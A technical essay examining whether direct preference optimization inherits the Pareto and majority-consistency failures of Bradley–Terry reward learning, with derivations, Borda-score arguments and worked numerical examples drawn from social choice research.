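# Does direct preference optimization inherit the Pareto and majority failures of Bradley–Terry reward learning?

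## How DPO learns from comparisons, and two tests from voting theory

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments of the form "this response is better than that one". Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model that scores each response numerically, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the statistical assumption behind most reward models, a 1952 formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers who study voting have proved that reward models built on this formula can, in some settings, rank responses in a way that contradicts a preference everybody shares, or a ranking that a majority supports on every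 pair. It is less obvious whether DPO has the same faults.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference dataset consists of prompts, pairs of responses to each prompt, and labels that record which response an annotator preferred. Datasets differ in how many people judge each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. But a second label doubles the cost, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats one label per pair as normal practice. Pairs can also come from rankings. In a procedure OpenAI described in 2022, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a comparison, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

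The preference share P(a≻b) is the fraction of potential labelers who prefer response a to response b. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and 60% of people rank them a≻b≻c while 40% rank them c≻a≻b. Everyone prefers a to b, so P(a≻b) = 1. Only the 60% group prefers a and b to c, so P(a≻c) and P(b≻c) are both 0.6. A dataset with a single label on the pair (a, c) would record one person's preference but not the 60–40 split.

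The Bradley–Terry model explains such shares by giving each response one number, its reward r. The chance that a person prefers a to b depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(a≻b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of zero gives a share of 50%, a gap of 0.405 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the gaps, so the shares stay the same.

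To fit rewards to data, one chooses those that make the observed labels most probable. In practice this means minimizing the negative log-likelihood. For a label in which response w won and response l lost, the loss is

−log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

and the total loss is the sum over all labels. With only two responses and a share p for the winner, the minimum lies exactly where σ of the gap equals p. With three or more responses an exact fit may not exist. In the three-response example, the 60% shares of a over c and of b over c each call for a gap of 0.405, which makes r(a) and r(b) equal. But everyone prefers a to b, and a share of 100% calls for an infinite gap. No set of rewards satisfies all three conditions, so the loss has to settle on a compromise, and most of the dispute about the Bradley–Terry model concerns which compromise it settles on.

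### From a reward to a trained model

The two-stage method takes the fitted reward and looks for a language model whose responses earn a high reward on average, with a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model. The reference model is usually the one from which training starts. For a given prompt x, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it. The objective is to maximize

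(average of r(y) over responses drawn from π) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained model moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.19. The penalty discourages the trained model from drifting into text on which nobody has tested the reward model.

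The parameter beta sets how strongly that drift is penalized, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference. Notation varies between papers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the inverse of beta in front of the KL term, so a larger beta in their formulas lets the model move further from the reference. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, multiply the reward by the number of comparisons, which makes the penalty matter less as the dataset grows.

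### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation of DPO starts from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by exp(r(y)/beta), and rescale so that the results add up to one:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) over all possible responses to the prompt. No other model does better, because the objective equals beta · log Z(x) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π_r.

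Nobody can add up Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every string the model could write. The two-stage method therefore approaches the solution gradually, through reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = beta · log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + beta · log Z(x).

The awkward term is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, and in a difference the term cancels:

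r(a) − r(b) = beta · log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) − beta · log(π_r(b)/π_ref(b)).

The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model in training in the place of π_r. For a comparison that w won and l lost, the DPO loss is

−log σ( beta · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − beta · log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ).

The quantity beta · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward of response y. It is positive if training has made y more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that the DPO loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward replacing the explicit one.

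Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preference shares and lead to the same trained model, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that every such family of rewards has exactly one member of the form beta · log(π/π_ref). So DPO can express whatever an explicit reward model can if the model is free to give any probability to every response (a tabular policy), but real language models don't have this freedom.

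Xu and colleagues derived the two methods side by side and compared them in simulations where 60% of a population liked one kind of message and 40% liked another. When annotators chose between two messages and the dataset was large enough, both methods produced models that consistently wrote the kind the 60% liked. When annotators chose from larger sets, both produced models that consistently wrote the kind the 40% liked. Ordinary DPO training doesn't use choices from larger sets, but the result is still informative because both methods failed on data that violated an assumption they share.

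To see how the loss behaves on a single pair, suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.02 to response a from the example and 0.04 to response c. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on probability ratios. Let beta be 0.1, the default in the original paper, which used 0.5 for summarization. At the start, the trained model equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on any label is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

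Now an annotator prefers a, and training shifts the model until a has probability 0.04 and c has 0.02. The two log-ratios are 0.693 and −0.693. The implicit rewards are a tenth of these, 0.069 and −0.069, so their gap is 0.139. The predicted chance that a person prefers a is σ(0.139), about 53.5%. The odds of a against c have quadrupled, but the loss has fallen only to 0.626 because beta shrinks the log-ratios before σ is applied.

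With many labels, 60% of them for a, each label for a raises the gap in proportion to 1 − σ, and each label for c lowers it in proportion to σ. These effects balance when σ is 0.6. That takes an implicit-reward gap of 0.405 and hence a log-ratio gap of 4.05, so the odds of a against c must grow by a factor of about 58, from 1 to 2 to near 29 to 1. When the trained model gives one of these two responses, it almost always gives a, even though only 60% of the labels favored it.

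### Training as a voting rule

A voting rule takes many people's rankings and returns one ranking or one winner. Preference training fits this description, with responses as the candidates, annotators as the voters, and the responses sorted by fitted reward as the collective ranking. Xiao and colleagues define reward modeling as an aggregation rule in this sense. Under DPO, responses can be ranked by implicit reward or by the model's own probabilities, and the two rankings can disagree.

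*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the limits of this analogy. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks them all. Annotators see a few samples from an endless space of possible texts, each sees only a small part of the data, and the trained model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate the voting axioms for unseen responses and unseen voters, with a margin that lets a method ignore trivially small preferences. The mathematical results on Bradley–Terry rewards, from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) and from Xiao and colleagues, mostly use the simpler versions for a fixed set of responses.

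Pareto optimality, or Pareto for short, requires the output to rank a above b when the preference for a is unanimous, meaning P(a≻b) = 1. In the three-response example, everyone prefers a to b, so a rule that returned c≻b≻a would violate the axiom, but one that returned a≻c≻b would not. Ge and colleagues count a preference as unanimous only if every voter holds it, whereas Xiao and colleagues require only that all existing comparisons of the pair agree, so a single label is enough.

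Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to output the majority ranking whenever one exists. The majority ranking places a above b exactly when P(a≻b) > 1/2, for every pair, so there can be at most one. In the example, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, so the majority ranking is a≻b≻c. A rule that returned a≻c≻b would fail, even though it keeps the right response on top and respects the unanimous pair. For restricted classes of reward, Ge and colleagues apply the axiom only if some reward in the class could produce the majority ranking.

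A Condorcet winner is a response a that a majority prefers to every other response, so P(a≻y) > 1/2 for every y ≠ a. Here the winner is a, with shares of 1 against b and 0.6 against c. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. The top response in a majority ranking is always a Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner can exist without a majority ranking, because majority preferences among the other responses may form a cycle.

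Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank a≻b≻c, a third rank b≻c≻a, and a third rank c≻a≻b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so any output satisfies pairwise majority consistency. A Bradley–Terry reward cannot represent the cycle either, since it would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). By symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and others that, with only three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows.

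Because the majority axiom does not apply in these cases, satisfying it does not guarantee a sensible winner. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an example with four responses, each described by a single number (0, 1, 2 and 1.5). The response at 1.5 is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the others in a majority vote. A linear reward can only rise or fall with the number, so it ranks the response at 0 or the one at 2 first, never the one at 1.5. A rule can therefore meet both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency and still fail to rank the Condorcet winner first.

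Ge and colleagues proved that linear reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss fail both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency, meaning that some set of rankings produces a violation, though not every set does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that linear rules of this kind satisfy Pareto in an idealized setting where the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space uniformly.

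### Different values or noisy labels

How much such a failure matters depends on why people disagree. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of what voting is for. In the first, voters have their own preferences and the aim is a fair compromise among them. In the second, some candidates really are better, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are.

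The axioms are most clearly appealing under the first idea. If one annotator wants a blunt answer and another wants a gentle one, there is no correct answer for the labels to approximate, so a training method can't be defended as an accurate estimator. We can still require it to follow preferences that everyone shares, and to follow majority preferences when they form a coherent ranking. Ge and colleagues make this argument for judging alignment methods by axioms. The second requirement, pairwise majority consistency, is easier to dispute than the first, Pareto. Every standard voting method satisfies Pareto in the ordinary setting, but only some satisfy pairwise majority consistency. Someone who cares about how widely acceptable a response is may reasonably reject pairwise majority consistency because it counts a narrow majority on one pair as much as a large one on another.

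The rival reading treats disagreement as error. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces it to Condorcet, who in 1785 supposed that each voter orders any pair of candidates correctly with the same fixed probability. If there are two candidates and voters are right more often than not, the majority's choice is the most likely to be correct. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents this argument alongside an axiomatic one, and both support majority rule when there are two options. With more candidates, the best rule depends on the kind of noise. Conitzer and Sandholm show that any rule that awards points for each place in a ranking is the best estimator under some noise model, so treating disagreement as noise does not by itself favor the majority ranking or any alternative.

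If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the share P(a≻b) exceeds one half precisely when r(a) exceeds r(b). The order of the true rewards is therefore the majority ranking, and cycles cannot occur. Unanimity cannot occur either, because it would require an infinite reward gap. With enough data and a flexible enough reward, fitting the model recovers the majority ranking. The failures occur only when the Bradley–Terry model does not describe the population, as in the three-response example.

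Evidence from real annotators suggests that their disagreements are not simply errors. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When three of them sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, they traced most to things like length, format, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also treats differing preference labels as expressions of plural values, but concedes that they remain hard to tell apart from mistakes in practice.

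In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels reflect no stable preference, because people asked for a judgment will produce one on the spot. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This finding concerns ratings of harm, and they accept that choices with a clear difference in quality probably do rest on stable preferences, with the remaining disagreement mostly random. But Zhang and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, so their evidence doesn't show whether each annotator would give the same answer a week later. A disagreement about length, for example, could reflect either a difference in taste or unstable answers. The axioms are worth defending to the extent that annotators would stand by the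 rankings behind their labels, and on contested prompts probably only some of them would.

There are three main views on whether DPO breaks the two axioms. The first is that it inherits the majority failure because it fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons. The second is that it does worse than a flexible reward model, because a language model with limited parameters cannot represent every reward and so may violate even unanimous preferences. The third is that the majority failure goes away in practice because most datasets have only one label for each pair.

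## The view that DPO inherits the majority failure by fitting the same model

On this view, the majority failure comes from fitting one number per response to labels from people who disagree, not from training a separate reward model. DPO also fits one number per response, an implicit reward, so it should produce the same ranking. For a tabular policy, whose probabilities are unrestricted, a short proof shows this, and a much older result about tournaments identifies the ranking.

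### Two losses with one optimum

In the derivation of DPO, each reward r has one best policy π_r for a fixed prompt, reference model and beta. Each policy that gives every response some probability is also the best policy for its own implicit reward. Two rewards have the same best policy only when they differ by a constant.

Xu and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that DPO and reward learning have the same optimum. Their proof, using the original DPO convention for beta, is as follows.

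1. Take any reward r and its best policy π_r. The DPO loss of π_r depends only on gaps between implicit rewards, and those gaps equal the gaps in r. So the Bradley–Terry loss of r and the DPO loss of π_r are the same number, whatever the dataset.
2. Let r̂ be a reward that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, and suppose that some policy π′ had a lower DPO loss than the best policy for r̂. The implicit reward of π′ would then have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r̂, which is impossible. So the best policy for r̂ minimizes the DPO loss.
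3. Conversely, if π* minimizes the DPO loss, its implicit reward must minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, and the best policy for that reward is π* again.

The proof requires a reward that attains the minimum loss, and some datasets have none because the loss keeps falling as a reward gap grows. It also requires every policy DPO can reach to correspond to a reward that the reward model can express. This holds for tabular models but generally not for real networks. Finally, the proof assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the fitted reward and that DPO training reaches the minimum of its loss. If a response appears in no comparison, neither loss constrains it, and the two methods then share a set of optima rather than a single one.

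Xu and colleagues used the lemma to extend to DPO a failure that reward learning shows when annotators choose from sets of more than two messages. Suppose a set holds two messages of the kind that 60% of people like and one of the kind that 40% like. The 60% split their choices evenly, so each of their two messages is picked 30% of the time, while the third is picked 40% of the time. A reward fitted to those frequencies scores the minority's message higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29. The paper proves a general version of this for reward learning, and the extension to DPO then takes a few lines. The lemma also covers pairwise labels, so tabular DPO learns the same ranking from them as Bradley–Terry reward learning does.

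One objection to calling the methods equivalent comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that if the reference model strongly favors the response people dislike, a model can lower its DPO loss and still give that response the higher probability. This is correct, but as they acknowledge, the optimum of the two-stage method has the same property, because its KL penalty also holds the model near the reference. The lemma guarantees only that both methods arrive at the same policy, not that this policy makes every preferred response the more probable one.

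### The optimum ranks by Borda score

A response's Borda score is its average preference share against the responses that annotators compare it with. The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each voter's last choice no points, the next one up one point, and so on. The two methods rank responses in the same order when annotators compare every pair equally often.

To see why the Bradley–Terry loss produces this order, start with a single pair. Let p be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let t be the reward gap r(y) − r(z). With many labels, the average loss on the pair is

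−p · log σ(t) − (1 − p) · log σ(−t),

and its slope in t is σ(t) − p, the predicted share minus the actual one. Raising r(y) widens the gap between y and all its opponents at once. The slope of the total loss in r(y) is therefore the sum of these differences over all opponents, and at the minimum it must be zero:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y≻z).

So the fitted model can be wrong about every single pair, provided that each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins.

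Adding one half to both sides, which counts a tie between y and itself, makes the left side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. The function f is the same for every response and strictly increasing. The right side is the Borda sum plus one half, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda sum. The argument doesn't assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it applies to the populations in which the voting failures occur.

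Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on computing tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in roughly its present form in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell brought it into the RLHF literature in 2024. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues extends it to the trained model, where a response with a higher Borda score gains more probability relative to the reference model.

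Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, states that the ratio of trained to reference probability is proportional to the Borda score, but its proof establishes only that the two have the same order. The chapter also warns that DPO stops matching any clean voting rule when the Bradley–Terry model does not fit the population's preferences, for instance because majority preferences are intransitive. That warning is too strong for the ranking by implicit reward, since the first-order condition holds whether or not the model fits.

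*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) derives the result directly from the DPO loss. The paper divides the population into types. Each type has its own reward function and makes noisy choices according to a Bradley–Terry model, but in general no single Bradley–Terry reward reproduces their combined choices. With unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank the responses by the chance that a random annotator prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative, which is again the Borda score.

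Shirali and colleagues would prefer DPO to maximize the average reward across types, and they show why it doesn't. Suppose half of all people have a reward gap of 4 in favor of a, and the other half have a gap of 1 in favor of b. The average gap is 1.5 in favor of a, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to 82% of people choosing a. But 98% of the first half and 27% of the second half choose a, for an overall share of about 63%. Neither DPO nor a separate reward model can recover the average gap, because both fit the shares.

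### The three-response example

In the running example (60% a≻b≻c, 40% c≻a≻b), the majority ranking is a≻b≻c. Let annotators compare all three pairs equally often, with enough labels that the observed frequencies match the preference shares. The Borda sums are then

- a: 1 against b and 0.6 against c, total 1.6;
- c: 0.4 against a and 0.4 against b, total 0.8;
- b: 0 against a and 0.6 against c, total 0.6.

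Only gaps between rewards matter, so set r(b) = 0. The first-order conditions for a and c are

σ(r(a)) + σ(r(a) − r(c)) = 1.6,

σ(r(c)) + σ(r(c) − r(a)) = 0.8,

and the condition for b follows from these two. Solving them numerically gives r(a) ≈ 1.55 and r(c) ≈ 0.31. So the fitted ranking is a≻c≻b. It puts c above b although 60% of people prefer b to c, which breaks pairwise majority consistency.

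| Pair | Actual preference share | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 100% | 82% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 60% | 42% |

Every prediction is off by the same amount, about 18 points, because each response's errors have to cancel. For example, the prediction for a is too low against b and too high against c. A reward gap large enough to fit the unanimous preference for a over b would make b's predicted total too low, so the fit places b closer to a than the unanimous preference implies. b still ranks last because it never beats a, while c beats a 40% of the time. This difference lowers b's reward relative to c's even though it doesn't measure how b compares with c.

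Rewards that follow the majority ranking fit the labels slightly worse. The minimum total loss, with each pair counted once, is 1.679. Requiring b and c to have equal rewards raises the minimum to 1.694, and putting b strictly above c raises it further. The difference is small, but with enough data it determines the ranking.

The reversal also occurs at shares other than 60%. If a fraction q of people rank a≻b≻c and everyone else ranks c≻a≻b, b has a Borda sum of q and c has 2(1 − q). The fitted ranking therefore puts c above b, against the majority's preference, whenever q is between one half and two thirds.

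Because the optima coincide, these numbers are also DPO's implicit rewards. With beta at 1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the optimal model produces a 67% of the time, c 19% and b 14%. A smaller beta doesn't change the implicit rewards but spreads the probabilities further apart. At 0.1, c is about 21 times as likely as b, though nearly all the probability goes to a.

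With a different minority ranking, the same failure can put the wrong response first. Suppose that 60% still rank a≻b≻c but the other 40% rank b≻c≻a. The majority ranking is still a≻b≻c, and a is now the first choice of 60% of people. The Borda sums are 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c, and the fitted rewards are about 1.24, 1.55 and 0. DPO therefore ranks b first, even though a is the Condorcet winner. With beta at 0.1 and an even reference, the trained model writes b about 21 times for every time it writes a.

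### Why Pareto survives

The theorem that implies the majority failure also implies that DPO respects unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, and take any third response z. If each person's ranking is consistent, anyone who prefers b to z also prefers a to z, so a's share against z is at least as large as b's. In the direct comparison, a has a share of 1 and b has 0. Therefore a's Borda sum exceeds b's by at least 1, and a gets the higher implicit reward. In the running example the lead is exactly 1, because a and b do equally well against c.

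The argument also works if people choose noisily, as in the model of Shirali and colleagues. Unanimity then means that every person's own reward is higher for a than for b. Each person is therefore more likely to pick a over z than to pick b over z, and the same is true of the average across people.

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia) gives a proof that does not use Borda scores. It assumes that a beats b more often than it loses to b, and that a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response. If a fit put b above a, swapping their rewards would make the observed labels more probable, so that fit could not be the best one. The proof works for the Bradley–Terry model and many others that turn reward gaps into probabilities. The running example narrowly fails this condition because a and b have equal records against c, but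 the Borda argument covers it.

They also explain why the axiom should refer to people, not labels. Suppose a dataset contains 100 labels for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a. Every pair has labels in only one direction. If that counted as unanimity, Pareto would require a≻b, b≻c and c≻a at once, which no method could satisfy. On Xiao and colleagues' looser definition, where a single label is enough, DPO's protection of unanimous preferences does not apply.

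Noothigattu and colleagues prove that adding a label for a over b never lowers a's fitted reward relative to any other response, or raises b's. Through the equivalence, DPO's implicit rewards also have this property when the policy is tabular, so an annotator who prefers a can't hurt it by labeling honestly.

In this setting, then, DPO inherits the majority failure of Bradley–Terry reward learning and no Pareto failure. The result rests on these conditions:

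- The policy can give any positive probability to every response, and the reference model gives every response some probability.
- The loss has a finite minimum, and training reaches it.
- There are enough labels, from people drawn at random, to reveal the preference shares.
- Annotators compare every pair equally often.
- The ranking in question is the one by implicit reward, not the one by the model's own probabilities.
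- For Pareto, each person's preferences are consistent.

The condition on the minimum can hold even when one response always beats another. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, a finite optimum exists if, among responses connected by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from each response to every other. In the example, b never beats a, but b sometimes beats c and c sometimes beats a, which is enough to keep the rewards finite.

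### The reply from Borda's defenders

Departing from the majority ranking is a fault only if the majority ranking was the right goal. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that these fits violate pairwise majority consistency, but decline to call their counterexamples pathological. They see a trade-off in which matching a strong preference on one pair means going against the majority on another.

Halpern and colleagues describe two advantages of the Borda ranking. It rewards responses that compare well with many alternatives, and it tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly objects to over a response that only a narrow majority supports. In the altered example, everyone ranks b first or second, while 40% of people rank a last, so a developer whose model has to serve all of them could reasonably want b. The standard complaint is that such a rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones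 that some people love and others hate.

That defense is weaker for the original example, where the fit still places c, the divisive response that 40% of people rank first and 60% rank last, above b. A defender has to appeal to strength of preference instead. Maskin makes this kind of argument in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Kenneth Arrow's condition requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how each person orders those two. Maskin considers this too strict because it excludes information about how strongly people feel. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a weaker condition together with axioms that nearly all voting rules satisfy. In the Stanford chapter's version, the weaker condition lets the collective order also depend on how many options each person places between the two.

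The comparison of b and c illustrates this argument. The 60% place b one position above c, and the 40% place c two positions above b, with a in between. Multiplying each group's share by the number of positions gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for c and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for b. The difference of 0.2 equals the difference between their Borda sums. If a gap of two positions really means a stronger preference than a gap of one, the fitted order makes sense.

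But distance in a ranking depends on what else is on the list. Without a, b beats c by 60 to 40. If we add a near-copy of a just below the original in everyone's ranking, the 40% place c three positions above b, and c's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6 even though nobody has changed their mind about b or c. Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-copies as a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

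Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the Borda score fails to reflect strength of preference. Three equally large groups judge summaries. One group strongly wants long summaries, with rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short. Another strongly wants short ones, with the rewards reversed. The third slightly prefers medium, with a reward of 1 for medium and 0 for the others. Short and long summaries each average a reward of 1.33, and medium ones average 1. The Borda score still ranks medium first, by a very small margin, because a random annotator picks medium over either alternative about 50.3% of the time. Majority rule also puts medium first here, so switching to it wouldn't help.

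They find a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When alternatives were sampled evenly, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people with neither affiliation. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. This is weaker evidence than the summary example because the rewards are estimates that depend on a choice model, and the respondents were reporting their own plans rather than judging which answer a language model should give.

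Processing the labels differently would not fix this, because Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can determine from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward. In one of their proofs, they add people who are indifferent between all responses. If nine tenths of a new population are indifferent and the remaining tenth have the original rewards multiplied by ten, the averages stay the same but the labels become closer to random. As the indifferent share grows and the other rewards are scaled up to match, even populations with opposite average rankings produce almost identical data. A Borda score computed from such labels may happen to track how strongly people feel, but there is no way to confirm this from the labels. Shirali and colleagues therefore propose a correction to DPO that pairs each comparison with another by the same annotator.

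## The view that DPO does worse because a language model cannot represent every reward

DPO respects unanimous preferences when the policy is tabular, because a tabular policy can match any reward. In a real language model, all responses share one set of parameters, so a training step that makes one answer more probable also changes the probabilities of many others. The model therefore cannot represent some rewards, and DPO finds the best of those it can. According to the second view, this makes DPO worse than a flexible Bradley–Terry reward model, since the best reward the language model can represent may reverse a preference that everyone shares.

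### A linear reward that reverses a unanimous preference

The proof that such reversals can happen concerns linear rewards. Each response y is described by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(y), and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, r(y) = w·φ(y). Training chooses only the weights w. A reward model works this way if developers train only the last layer of its network.

The main theorem of Ge and colleagues shows that any rule that picks the weights by minimizing a total loss over comparisons fails both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency, as long as the loss meets some mild conditions. The loss must be convex, and some reward gap must give a lower loss than a gap of zero. It must also either be strictly convex or never fall as the gap grows in the wrong direction. The Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses all qualify. These rules fail even when every voter supplies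 a complete ranking that some linear reward can produce, so missing labels and inexpressible preferences cannot explain the failure.

The proof uses six responses with two features each. Three are a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). The other three are near-copies, with a' and b' a small distance ε to the left of a and b, and c' at (−ε, δε). Suppose that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that 70% of people rank a≻a'≻b≻b'≻c'≻c, and that the other 30% rank c'≻c≻b'≻b≻a'≻a. The two groups disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs, but everyone prefers c' to c.

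The weights (−1, 0) produce the 30% group's ranking, and the weights (1, 2/δ), here (1, 4), produce the 70% group's. The paper lists (1, 1) for the larger group, which appears to be a mistake, because those weights give c' a reward of −0.05 and c a reward of 0. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* also notes an incorrect vector in the proof and says the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

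Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss numerically gives weights of about (0.531, 0.084).

| Response | Features | Fitted linear reward | Borda sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1.146 | 3.5 |
| a' | (1.9, 1) | 1.093 | 3.1 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.615 | 2.7 |
| b' | (0.9, 1) | 0.562 | 2.3 |
| c' | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.049 | 2.2 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.2 |

The fit puts c' about 0.05 below c even though everyone prefers c', so it violates Pareto. The majority ranking is the 70% group's ranking, which a linear reward can produce, so the same reversal violates pairwise majority consistency.

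An unrestricted reward fitted to the same data avoids both failures. It ranks the responses by their Borda sums, which order all six as the majority does, and it puts c' about 0.78 above c. Both failures in this example therefore come from limiting the reward to two features. The majority failure in the three-response example has a different cause, since it occurs even when the rewards are unrestricted.

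The fit gets this pair wrong because ranking c' above c would make the other pairs fit worse. That ranking requires the second weight to be more than twice the first. The gap between a and b is the first weight, and the gap between b and c is the sum of the two. If the second weight were twice the first, b would lead c by three times as much as a leads b, although people split 70–30 on both pairs. Forcing c' level with c therefore raises the minimum total loss from 9.52 to 9.57. The loss falls by about 0.025 on the unanimous pair but rises by about 0.076 on the others.

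*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains this by how disagreement limits the size of the reward's weights. If everyone agreed on everything, scaling up the right weights would bring every loss close to zero. When groups disagree, large weights incur a heavy loss from whichever group they contradict, so the weights stay moderate. Comparisons between responses with very different features then have the most influence on the weights' direction. The paper shows that four responses are enough for a violation. With two features, three responses that don't lie on a line are too few, because a linear reward can then give them any values and behaves like a tabular one.

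The two responses that the fit ranks wrongly, c and c', are near-duplicates. Their features are 0.11 apart, whereas those of any two responses that aren't near-duplicates are at least 0.9 apart. The fitted model predicts that 48.8% of people prefer c', which is almost a tie, when the preference is actually unanimous. This error matters when the features miss a difference that readers care about. For example, two medical answers that differ in one digit of a dose might have nearly identical features, but every reader who noticed the difference would prefer the correct one.

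### From linear rewards to DPO

Ge and colleagues proved their theorem for reward models and didn't extend it to DPO. For a log-linear policy, the extension is a short derivation from the definitions. Such a policy gives response y a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(y)), where θ is its parameter vector. Let the reference model have the same form with parameters θ₀. Taking logarithms,

beta · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = beta · (θ − θ₀)·φ(y) + constant,

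where the constant is the same for every response to the prompt. It cancels in comparisons, so the implicit-reward gap between a and b is

beta · (θ − θ₀)·(φ(a) − φ(b)).

If w = beta · (θ − θ₀), the DPO loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss of the linear reward w·φ. For any positive beta, w can be any vector because θ can. DPO therefore solves the same minimization problem as the linear reward model and finds the same w, with θ = θ₀ + w/beta, so it inherits both failures.

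In the six-response example with beta at 0.1, training moves θ by about (5.3, 0.8). This lowers the odds of c' against c to 0.61 times their value under the reference model. If the reference model generated the two equally often, the trained model generates c about 1.6 times as often as c', although no annotator preferred c.

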